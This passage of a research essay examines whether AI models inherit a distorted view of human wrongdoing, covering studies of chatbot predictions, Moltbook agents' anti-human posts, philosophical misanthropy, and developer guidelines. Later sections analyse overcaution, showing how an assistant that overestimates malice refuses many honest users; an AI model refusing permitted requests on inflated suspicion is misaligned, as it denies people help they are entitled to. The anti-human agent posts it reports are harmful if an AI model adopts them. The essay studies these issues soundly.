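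Keeping money that an experimenter has handed you isn't obviously wrong, so these games are weak evidence about wrongdoing. Eight of the experiments are more relevant, because the dictator could also take money from the other player. GPT-4 predicted that people would give some money on average, but on average they took some. In another experiment, participants had two options, and the instructions described the selfish one as stealing. GPT-4 predicted that 55% would refrain, but only 29% did.

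Capraro and colleagues suggest that either the training text or the later training could have made GPT-4 so optimistic. They couldn't tell which because they had only the finished chatbot. They also compared its predictions with how people behaved, not with the predictions of human forecasters, who might have been too optimistic as well. In the lost-wallet study, both the public and the economists expected more empty wallets to be returned than actually were.

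Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had three chatbots play games in which one player sends money and trusts the other to return some. ChatGPT-4 generally showed more trust and returned more than the 82 women in the human comparison group. This doesn't show that it would expect the women to be generous, because a model's predictions about people can differ from how it plays.

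*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions on how well they predict 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. The players divided a sum of money, haggled over a price, decided whether to believe a seller who could lie about a product, or chose whether to cooperate with a partner. For each decision, the researchers recorded the probability a model gave each option, such as "accept" or "reject", and calculated how closely these probabilities tracked the real choices. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

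The post-trained models usually did better in single-round games, and also did better in the opening round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards textbook or socially approved behaviour. Such predictions work reasonably well until players start to reward or punish each other for what happened in earlier rounds. Asking for a prediction of what a human would do, or describing the player as selfish, didn't remove the base models' advantage.

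But these results don't show that post-trained models are too charitable. Shapira and colleagues scored the models by correlation, which measures whether predictions rise and fall with the behaviour. Suppose people cooperate 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in three situations, and a model predicts 50%, 70% and 90%. Its correlation is perfect, but it overestimates cooperation by 30 points each time. So base models may be better at predicting when people retaliate and still be just as wrong about how often people cooperate overall.

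### What survives a retelling

The best-known contrary evidence comes from a 2023 study by Acerbi and Stubbersfield. They had ChatGPT retell stories in chains, with each retelling based on the one before, and measured which details survived. ChatGPT kept negative details better than positive ones, as people do in similar experiments. According to *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), such chains also show a human-like preference for threats, social information and gender stereotypes.

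*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, an article about experiments on how culture spreads, treats language models' preference for negative details as evidence about people too. It reasons that the models learned from text on the internet, so their preference suggests that people also favour negative details when they write outside the laboratory. This is plausible, but ChatGPT's post-training may also have affected the result.

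*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* had 1,068 people rate retellings by humans and by ChatGPT, and found that the emotion in ChatGPT's versions stayed stable. The study suggests a way to reconcile this with Acerbi and Stubbersfield's earlier result. They counted which original details survived and ignored anything new, so a reteller could keep the negative details and add enough other material to balance them.

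In more recent chains, emotional language faded, particularly negative emotion with a moral charge. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts through 100 steps with the model Gemini 3.0 Flash and repeated each chain 100 times. At every step, they told the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. This result is nearly the opposite of what the 2023 study would lead us to expect, but the model was different, and an instruction to pass on what is important probably favours facts over feelings.

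A calmer account may still be unfair. In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara used an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. Only about a third of the 26 details they tracked survived the chain. Names and places lasted best, while quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. If a crime report lost its expressions of doubt in the same way, "police suspect the cashier" could become "the cashier stole the money", and the report would record a wrong that may never have happened. This is a guess, because nobody in the library story was accused of anything.

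### Fear in generated images

Image generators also learn from material that people chose to publish, and some of them seem to make pictures darker than the user asked for. *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) examined 10,000 requests that people had typed into the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the resulting pictures. One program classified the emotions in each request, and another the emotion in each picture. About 60% of the fearful requests led to fearful pictures, but so did nearly 40% of the requests without fear. Both rates were higher for fear than for any other emotion. Fear also came first when Mehta and Buntain tried 1,642 of the requests on two newer generators, Stable Diffusion XL and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5.

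In the University of Maryland's *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'* (2025), Buntain proposes that people respond more to negative pictures, so the social media posts that developers use for training already skew negative. On this account, image generators then produce more negative pictures, people post them online, and developers train the next generation of models on them. This could be right, but the study did not measure the training pictures or the proposed cycle.

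Some of the skew may come from the classifiers. The image classifier had to assign exactly one emotion to each picture and had no neutral category, while the text classifier could find several emotions in the same request. A request for a ruined castle in fog at night doesn't mention fear, but a picture that fits it may well look frightening. Still, the image classifier doesn't seem to label pictures as fearful by default. On a separate set of photographs, it wrongly reported fear less than 20% of the time, and it tended to classify images of random noise as joyful.

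Even if the skew is real, it is toward fear rather than wrongdoing. An image generator that adds storm clouds to every landscape produces frightening pictures, but they show nothing about how people behave.

### Agents writing about humans

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, accepts posts only from AI agents, so people can take part only through their own agents. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword search on 137,485 posts from its first days and found 13,644 pro-human posts and 646 anti-human ones, a ratio of 21 to 1. Nearly 90% of posts were neither. Yet the highest-scoring post, with 730,718 upvotes, was titled "NUCLEAR WAR", and Zhang and colleagues class it among the anti-human manifestos. Someone who read only the most popular posts would have formed a very different impression of the site.

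Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, seem to contradict this. They searched more than a million Moltbook posts, up to April 2026, for sentences that generalise about humans, such as "humans are" followed by some quality, or "why do humans always" followed by some habit. GPT-5.1 then decided whether each sentence judged humans as a group, what the judgement was about and whether it was negative. These are the results for the 5,248 sentences that passed judgement on one of four qualities:

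| Quality | Share of all judgements | Share of that quality's judgements that were negative |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 68.5% | 78% |
| Autonomy | 13.2% | 62% |
| Morality | 9.2% | 76% |
| Friendliness | 9.1% | 49% |

About 73% of the agents' judgements of humans were negative, but in these the agents mostly described people as slow, forgetful or unable to understand what an agent was doing, rather than as cruel or dishonest.

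When agents judged human morality, about three quarters of their judgements were negative, much the same as for competence. They typically accused people of hypocrisy for demanding honesty from AI systems without being honest themselves. But such criticism was rare, with about 370 sentences in more than a million posts.

The 73% also depends on leaving out another 5,695 general statements that mostly described humans without judging them, for example how they think or what customs they have. Xu and colleagues classed 85% of these as neutral. If we include them, the negative share falls to between 35% and 43%.

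The two Moltbook studies can both be right because they counted different things. An agent that thanks its owner for fixing a bug may count as pro-human in a keyword search, but it hasn't generalised about humanity. "Humans can't read logs" is a negative generalisation, but a search for hostile keywords would probably miss it. Neither method shows how honest a typical agent would say people are if asked.

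It is also hard to know how much of the writing reflects the models rather than their owners, since an owner who wants attention can tell an agent to write a manifesto against humanity. Zhang and colleagues found that activity on Moltbook peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were directing many of the agents. About one agent in seven showed signs of belonging to a coordinated group, and the largest operation posted the same message 2,411 times under 136 names.

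Evidence from an older site, Chirper.ai, suggests that such instructions matter. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, studied 7 million posts written by about 32,000 agents there in 2023 and 2024. Posts about humans contained less joy than other posts and slightly more anger, but also more optimism. The agents split into pro-human and anti-human camps. Most had started with a backstory, a short description of the character they should play. From the backstory alone, a program predicted an agent's camp with a score of about 80 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding information about the other agents that the agent followed raised the score only to 83. Hashemi and Macy see the increase as a sign that agents influence each other, but most of the program's accuracy came from the backstory.

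Negative posts attract attention on Moltbook, as negative headlines do among people. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) classified almost 2.9 million posts, of which 8% were negative and 12% positive. Negative posts received 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones, but most of those comments were neutral and only about 30% were negative. These figures cover posts on every subject, so they measure the tone of the site rather than what agents write about humans.

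### The missing test

None of these studies asked a model how many people steal, lie to their partners or hit someone in a year, and then compared its answers with surveys.

A test that did so, with a base model and its post-trained version, would have to cover good acts as well as wrongs, and both rare and common acts of each kind. A model that overestimates robbery might be cynical, but it might also overestimate every rare thing, including kidney donations to strangers. The pattern of errors would help to show which:

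| What the model does | Rare wrongs | Common wrongs | Rare good acts | Common good acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs towards suspicion | Too high | Too high | Too low | Too low |
| Errs towards charity | Too low | Too low | Too high | Too high |
| Favours what writers find unusual | Too high | Too low | Too high | Too low |
| Guesses near the middle when unsure | Too high | Too low | Too high | Too low |

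A model that guesses near the middle of the scale would overestimate rare acts and underestimate common ones, and so would a model that follows text favoring the unusual. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could compare acts that are about equally common but written about at very different rates. Shoplifting and handing back excess change might work, if surveys found similar rates for both. A model that follows the text should make different errors on the two acts, while one that only guesses near the middle should make similar errors.

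They could score each answer with odds:

**error = odds in the model's estimate ÷ odds in the survey**

The error is the model's odds divided by the survey's odds, so a value above 1 means the estimate is too high. If a survey finds that 2% of adults shoplifted last year and the model estimates 4%, the error is about 2. Using odds makes an estimate of 96% for something that 98% of people do an equally large error in the other direction.

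Surveys have their own errors, so for some wrongs the right answer would have to be a range. The two American questionnaires that gave such different figures for rape show how wide that range might be. A model may also have memorised a survey's published result, and then a correct answer wouldn't reveal much about its general picture of people. Some of the questions should therefore come from surveys that were published after its training ended.

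The base model is the hardest part, as Wu and Shi discovered. Instead of asking it for ratings, researchers could measure the probability it gives to different numbers after a phrase such as "Out of 1,000 adults, the number who shoplifted last year was". They should first try this with a trait that has no moral side, such as left-handedness. If the base model can't give a sensible estimate for that, its estimate for shoplifting would be no more informative than its ratings of Dr Bauer.

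If the base model overestimated wrongs and the post-trained version underestimated them, post-training would be the likely source of the charity that Wu and Shi observed. If both underestimated wrongs by about the same amount, the charity would have come from pretraining, even though the training text contains many murders.

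## What verdict on humanity the record can support

Accurate figures for how many people steal, lie or hit someone wouldn't by themselves show whether humanity is good or bad, because somebody would still have to decide how much each wrong counts and what to compare people with. A few philosophers have argued for philosophical misanthropy, a reasoned negative verdict on humanity as a whole, which is different from hating people. They could accept that newspapers exaggerate how common murder is without changing their minds.

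### What philosophical misanthropes condemn

Much of the recent discussion starts from David Cooper's book *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018). Cooper condemns human life as it has come to be because he thinks it is full of moral and other failings. He is judging humankind collectively, so a misanthrope can still admire particular people. Jonathan Swift wrote that he detested "that animal called man" but loved John, Peter and Thomas. Cooper's main evidence is how people treat animals, which generally lack the vices he finds in people.

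Building on Cooper's account, Kidd (2021) defines misanthropy in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be". The historian Rutger Bregman argues in *Humankind* that most people are decent deep down. Kidd thinks this is irrelevant even if true, since misanthropes, on this definition, condemn what people have become and not what they are like underneath. In *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy*, Kidd adds that social practices and institutions encourage people's failings.

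Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, puts more of the blame on individuals. He worries that people who blame agriculture or capitalism forget who created these institutions and keeps them going. His argument has four premises:

1. Humans have committed many atrocities, and still do.
2. A great many humans carried out these atrocities or made them possible.
3. Many humans aren't serious about being moral.
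4. Many humans have good features, but their bad features matter more.

He concludes that humans in general are morally bad. He thinks the premises strongly support this conclusion but don't prove it, and he accepts that other descriptions of humanity are also reasonable.

Benatar (2015), in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, relies more on harm. He argues that humans cause so much pain and death, to each other and to animals, that we have a presumptive duty not to create more humans. An argument from harm doesn't require most people to be wicked, because a few people with armies can do a great deal of harm.

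### Why a fairer newspaper wouldn't refute them

Kidd uses the term "confinement strategies" for replies that acknowledge human failings but confine them to unusual people, such as psychopaths, or unusual conditions, such as civil war. Pointing out that the news is sensational is one of these strategies. If newspapers cover murder far out of proportion to how often it happens, murderers are rarer than readers think, and their crimes are little evidence about anyone else. Following Cooper, Kidd answers that a misanthrope has to show that failings occur almost everywhere and are deeply rooted in how people live.

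The failings Cooper has in mind are mostly ordinary. Halwani (2024), in *Virtuous Misanthropes*, lists six groups of them from Cooper's book: hatred, loutishness, mindlessness, bad faith, vanity and greed. They include spite, rudeness, carelessness, self-deceit and ingratitude, which rarely make the news. Halwani's own example is a woman he saw kick a pigeon that was in her way on the pavement, then swear at a bystander who objected. Misanthropes would still have all this evidence if newspapers stopped covering murder. A complete record might even strengthen their case, since writers leave out most small wrongs and have often failed to see grave ones that their society accepted.

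Selective reporting weakens part of Svoboda's case. He tells readers to judge humanity mainly by the events of its history, and says that events without violence or oppression are exceptional among those historians consider important. Gandhi's complaint applies here. Historians seldom consider peace an event, so a list of important events is poor evidence of how people usually behave. Selective reporting doesn't cast doubt on his first premise, however. As Svoboda points out, the European colonisation of the Americas was brutally unjust whether it killed 100 million Native Americans or 50 million.

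Svoboda's opening thought experiment has the same weakness. A space probe finds a planet whose dominant species is causing a mass extinction that it has the means to stop. The probe also intercepts the species' signals, which show that war and domination drove almost all the major events in its recorded history. Svoboda expects us to condemn this species and then recognise ourselves in it. The extinction is strong evidence because the probe observes it directly. The history is weaker evidence because it includes only what the species thought worth recording. An alien who intercepted the New York Times, for example, might conclude that terrorism kills more Americans than cancer and heart disease combined.

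Svoboda's second and third premises concern ordinary people, so they don't depend on crime news. But some of his evidence for them is weak, as he admits. When he asked students what they would do with a magic ring that let them act without consequences, nearly all said they would steal or deceive, and nobody refused on principle. Real behaviour in the lost-wallet study was less bleak than these answers.

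Svoboda has a better case in factory farming. Most people think it wrong to hurt a pet for no good reason, and farms cause similar suffering to billions of animals so that people can have cheap meat. He says almost all of his students keep buying the products after learning the details. Readers who think people have no direct duties to animals may reject the example, but Kant held that view and still condemned cruelty to animals. The evidence here is what ordinary people do every day, so correcting crime reporting would not affect it.

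Gaps in the record could also excuse ordinary people, who can't oppose a wrong they have never heard of. Svoboda replies that people often avoid finding out, and that many who do find out don't change. This reply seems fair for factory farming, since anyone can watch videos of it, but less fair to people whose governments burned the evidence.

### How much a wrong should count

The most natural reply to the misanthropes is that people also do good. Studies of everyday conduct find at least as much good as harm. Halwani answers that much human goodness is a response to human failure, as when somebody comforts a victim of injustice. This is true of some good acts, but not of a cousin passing the bread or a hotel clerk returning a lost key.

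Svoboda relies instead on the claim that a bad feature counts for significantly more than an otherwise equal good one, which he calls the Asymmetry Thesis. In his view, someone who has committed one murder and saved five lives is above all a murderer. He compares the murder to a slash that can ruin a painting even if 95% of the canvas is untouched. Many people share this intuition, including the students Rozin and Royzman asked what it would take to forgive a murderer.

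But Svoboda doesn't say how much more a bad feature counts, and he doubts that anyone can measure moral value at all. The verdict depends heavily on this number. If we set aside his doubts and assume that all acts are equally large, the rule is:

**the balance is negative if: weight of a wrong × number of wrongs > number of good acts**

In Hofmann's text-message study, participants did, received or saw between 1.7 and 2.2 moral acts for each immoral one. The balance is positive if a wrong counts one and a half times as much as a good act, but negative if it counts three times as much. Two people could therefore agree on what happened and still reach opposite verdicts.

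If wrongs are weighted heavily enough, almost any species would count as bad. Creatures who did a thousand kindnesses for every wrong of similar size would fail the test if a wrong counted 1,001 times as much as a kindness. So Svoboda needs a reason to choose a weight that condemns humans without also condemning almost every species we can imagine.

He appeals to common sense, but negativity bias could explain why people agree with him. The same bias that makes people feel losing money more strongly than winning it may also affect how they judge the murderer.

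Someone who condemns humanity for its murders could argue that saving strangers doesn't make up for the wrong done to a particular victim. That is a good reason to keep blaming the murderer, but a much weaker reason to condemn humanity, because murderers and rescuers are mostly different people. A nurse who has saved five lives doesn't become a worse person because a stranger in another country has killed someone.

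### Bad compared with what

A verdict also needs a standard, and Cooper's comparison with animals seems unfair to people because animals avoid most human vices by being incapable of them. A cat that plays with an injured mouse isn't cruel as a person would be, but it also can't decide to spare the mouse out of pity. It is odd to credit animals for lacking vices when we don't blame them for lacking virtues.

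People today can also be judged against a better past or against what they could become, and Kidd describes misanthropes of both kinds. Comparisons with the past are risky because, as Mastroianni and Gilbert found, people tend to see a moral decline that yearly surveys don't show. Comparisons with a better future need no historical evidence, but any imperfect society would fail them.

Svoboda judges people by common-sense morality, which includes rules against killing, lying and hypocrisy. He suspects that most people seem decent only because we compare them with the worst offenders. But most people obey the rule against assault nearly all the time. Kant would reply that this proves little, since we usually have nothing to gain from attacking strangers, and that the real test comes when doing right requires a sacrifice. Svoboda finds it plausible that people rarely act out of real respect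 for morality. No record of behaviour can settle that, because behaviour doesn't directly reveal motives. Still, in the lost-wallet study, most of the employees who received the wallets with the most money reported them, though they could have kept the money.

Humanity may also be the wrong thing to judge. Gerber (2021), in *A Word Against Misanthropy*, objects that misanthropy fails to make important distinctions about vulnerability and moral responsibility. For example, slavery had far more victims than slaveholders, and a verdict that humanity is bad because of slavery condemns both. Svoboda himself says that slaves and other exploited people didn't choose their condition. But specifying who did wrong more carefully weakens his evidence for a conclusion about humans in general.

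*An error theory for misanthropy* raises the objection that most people don't experience life as full of moral failings. It suggests misanthropes can answer that people habitually ignore or suppress such failings. This answer has some independent support, since victims don't report many crimes and wrongdoers hide others. But it makes misanthropy hard to test, because it lets misanthropes count bad experiences as evidence for their verdict and dismiss good ones as failures to notice wrongdoing.

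The written record supports the claims that people have committed atrocities in many times and places, that ordinary people have often taken part, and that petty dishonesty is common. It can't establish that humans are good or that they are bad. Either verdict depends on how heavily we weigh wrongdoing against good conduct and what standard we judge people by, and the record doesn't settle those questions.

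### Three judgements an AI system could make

A chatbot's answers can depend on three kinds of judgment about people, and a different kind of skew matters to each. The first is a verdict on humankind, which a user asks for by asking whether people are bad. Most requests never raise that question, but many require the second kind, an expectation about somebody, such as whether a user who asks about other people's passwords is a thief. The third is a view that the developer has written into the system, for example that it should treat users as honest.

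| Judgement | Example | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation about a person | "This user is probably not a thief" | Wrong frequencies for people in that situation |
| Verdict on humankind | "People are mostly bad" | Missing wrongs, missing kindness, and how much each counts |
| View written in by the developer | "Treat users as honest" | The developer's own assumptions |

When an AI system estimates how likely people are to do wrong, the main danger in its training text is the over-reporting of crime. A system that based its estimates on crime stories would treat far too many people as suspects. Even an accurate crime rate for the whole population could be wrong for a particular system's users, because people who use a gardening app may differ from people who use a tool for breaking into computers.

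The over-reporting of murder matters less to a verdict on humanity than the omission of ordinary acts, such as small lies and small favours, because misanthropes can make their case without citing murder.

### A warning sign in a request

Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to an assistant is malicious, and that a user asks how to move money out of an account in somebody else's name. The user may be a thief, an executor, or a son who looks after his father's affairs. If half of all malicious requests contain a warning sign like this one, and 5% of the others do, the sign is ten times as likely to appear in a malicious request as in any other.

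| Out of 100,000 requests | Malicious | Not malicious |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 |
| Requests with the warning sign | 50 | 4,995 |

Only 50 of the 5,045 requests with the sign are malicious, or about 1%. The general rule is:

**odds after the sign = odds before the sign × how many times likelier the sign is in malicious requests**

Now suppose the system assumes one request in 20 is malicious. Its odds are 1 to 19 before the sign and 10 to 19 after it, a chance of about 34%. The system has interpreted the sign correctly, so the whole error comes from the rate it assumed.

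The error changes what the system concludes it should do. If the chance is 1%, refusing every request with the sign turns away about 100 honest people for each malicious one. That makes sense only if helping one thief does at least 100 times as much harm as turning away one honest person. At 34%, the system would expect to turn away only about two honest people for each malicious one, so it would refuse even if helping a thief did only twice as much harm. For the most dangerous requests, such as those whose answers could help someone kill thousands of people, refusal may be right at either estimate.

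Assuming too little malice causes the opposite error. Suppose a money-transfer service attracts fraudsters, so that one request in 20 is malicious. The true chance that a request with the sign is malicious is then 34%. A system that assumes one malicious request in 100,000 will estimate 0.01%. Out of 1,000 requests with the sign, about 345 will come from fraudsters, and the system will probably help them all.

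A charitable system can also start from the right figure but give the sign too little weight. If it treats the sign as twice as likely in malicious requests as in others, when it is ten times as likely, it will estimate the chance that a request on the transfer service is malicious at about 10% instead of 34%.

The person under suspicion is often someone other than the user. A woman might ask how to stop arguing with her boyfriend, and mention that he keeps her bank card and reads her messages because he worries about her. If the assistant accepts his explanation, it may advise her to be more patient with a man who is abusing her. Chatbots that attribute less malice to others than people do could be prone to this mistake, though the evidence that chatbots judge people this way comes from a story about a whistleblower, not from cases of abuse.

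### What the developers have written

Developers try to influence these judgements directly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and character the company wants its Claude models to have. Unless there are signs to the contrary, Claude is supposed to treat a user like an adult member of the public whom it trusts fairly well but not unconditionally. Anthropic also lists assuming bad intentions on thin evidence among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

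Because Claude usually can't check who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across the group. It should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It can help with other requests even if most senders mean harm, as long as the answer would do little damage or have large benefits.

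This advice is sound because it accounts for both the chance of malice and the harm. But if the model's imagined senders come from crime fiction, too many of them will be criminals, and the model could follow the advice carefully and still refuse too often.

Anthropic writes that people who create powerful AI models can help them "embody the best in humanity". This is an aim for the models, and it implies only that some of humanity isn't worth copying. The company also describes the human record of culture, history and philosophy as a better ethical resource than anything it could write itself. The record contains a lot of killing, but it also contains what people have written against killing, so it can be a good source of ideas about how people should behave even if it is a poor sample of how they do behave.

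OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The first version, from 2024, listed "Assume best intentions from the user or developer" among the default behaviours, as the blogger thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In one example from that version, a user asks for tips on shoplifting and the assistant declines. The user then says he runs a small shop and wants to know which methods to look out for, and the assistant helps. A thief could tell the same story, so the assistant risks helping thieves in order to be useful to shopkeepers. When OpenAI introduced a revised version in February 2025, it described one part as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against helping anyone cause harm.

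An instruction to assume the best of people is a rule of conduct and need not be a correct prediction. A librarian can hand over a book on poisons without asking why the reader wants it, while accepting that some readers may have been poisoners.

In its 2026 article, OpenAI says it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because that would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same concern applies at least as strongly to a verdict on humanity as a whole.

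### Possible remedies

Developers could try to correct a skewed picture of people by changing the training text. This has the advantage of affecting everything the model does, including the stories it writes. Small changes were enough in Tice and colleagues' experiments, but those used stories about AI. Nobody knows how much writing about decent people it would take to produce an accurate picture of humans.

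Training text cannot realistically match the proportion of wrongdoing in real life. On the earlier assumption of ten dealings a day, about one dealing in 157,000 is a violent crime. At ten words per dealing, the text would need about 1.6 million words on ordinary dealings, roughly the length of 16 novels, for every violent crime it mentioned. Removing crime reports would be easier, but a model trained on little text about fraud and abuse would probably be worse at recognising them.

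Supplying base rates is more precise. A developer could have reviewers count the malicious requests in a random sample from each kind of service, then give the system the results. In the invented example, this would lower the estimate from 34% to 1% without reducing the weight the system gives the warning sign. On the money-transfer service, it would raise an estimate that was too low.

These figures would also miss some malice, because reviewers would count only what they recognised, and a good fraudster looks like an honest customer. Applying even accurate figures to individuals can be unfair. Most violent offenders are men, but that doesn't justify treating every man who asks about kitchen knives as a suspect. Base rates also can't settle the verdict on humankind, which depends on how much each act should count.

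Developers could instead instruct a system to take a favourable view of people. Preston-Roedder (2013) argues in *Faith in Humanity* that faith in other people's decency is an important moral virtue, even though it can lead someone to judgements that are somewhat irrational given the evidence. He is writing about people rather than AI systems, but his argument offers a reason for this approach. A trusting assistant would also avoid insulting the many honest users who ask an awkward question.

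The argument is weaker for an assistant than for a person. A man who lends money to an unreliable neighbour out of faith in him mostly risks his own money. If an assistant trusts a fraudster, the loss falls on someone who never agreed to the risk, and the assistant may repeat the mistake in thousands of conversations.

Telling a model that people are better than it thinks could also make it less accurate. GPT-4, for example, already overestimated people's generosity in economic games, so the instruction would increase its error. It would also hide the error, because a model that had learned to praise humanity would give reassuring answers whether or not its estimates were accurate. Developers can get most of the benefit by asking the model to be courteous, which doesn't require false beliefs about how often people lie.

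Finally, developers could leave the verdict on humanity open. When a user asks whether people are bad, the model could give the evidence, explain that the answer depends on how much weight wrongs are given and what humanity is compared with, and let the user decide. Even Svoboda accepts that other verdicts are reasonable, so a company that trained its models to assert either his view or the opposite would claim more certainty than he does.

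Openness about the verdict on humanity can turn into evasion about particular wrongs. A system might decline to say whether slavery was wrong because people disagree about humanity, but these are separate questions. Someone can be sure that the slave trade was a terrible wrong without being sure what it shows about a species that includes the people who were enslaved.

Leaving the verdict open also does not correct the system's expectations. An assistant that gives a balanced answer about human nature may still suspect an honest executor of theft, so developers would need to measure its errors in ordinary requests as well. If it suspects too many people, they should correct its estimate only as far as the evidence supports. If they go further, the assistant will turn away fewer honest sons and executors but will also protect fewer people from thieves.
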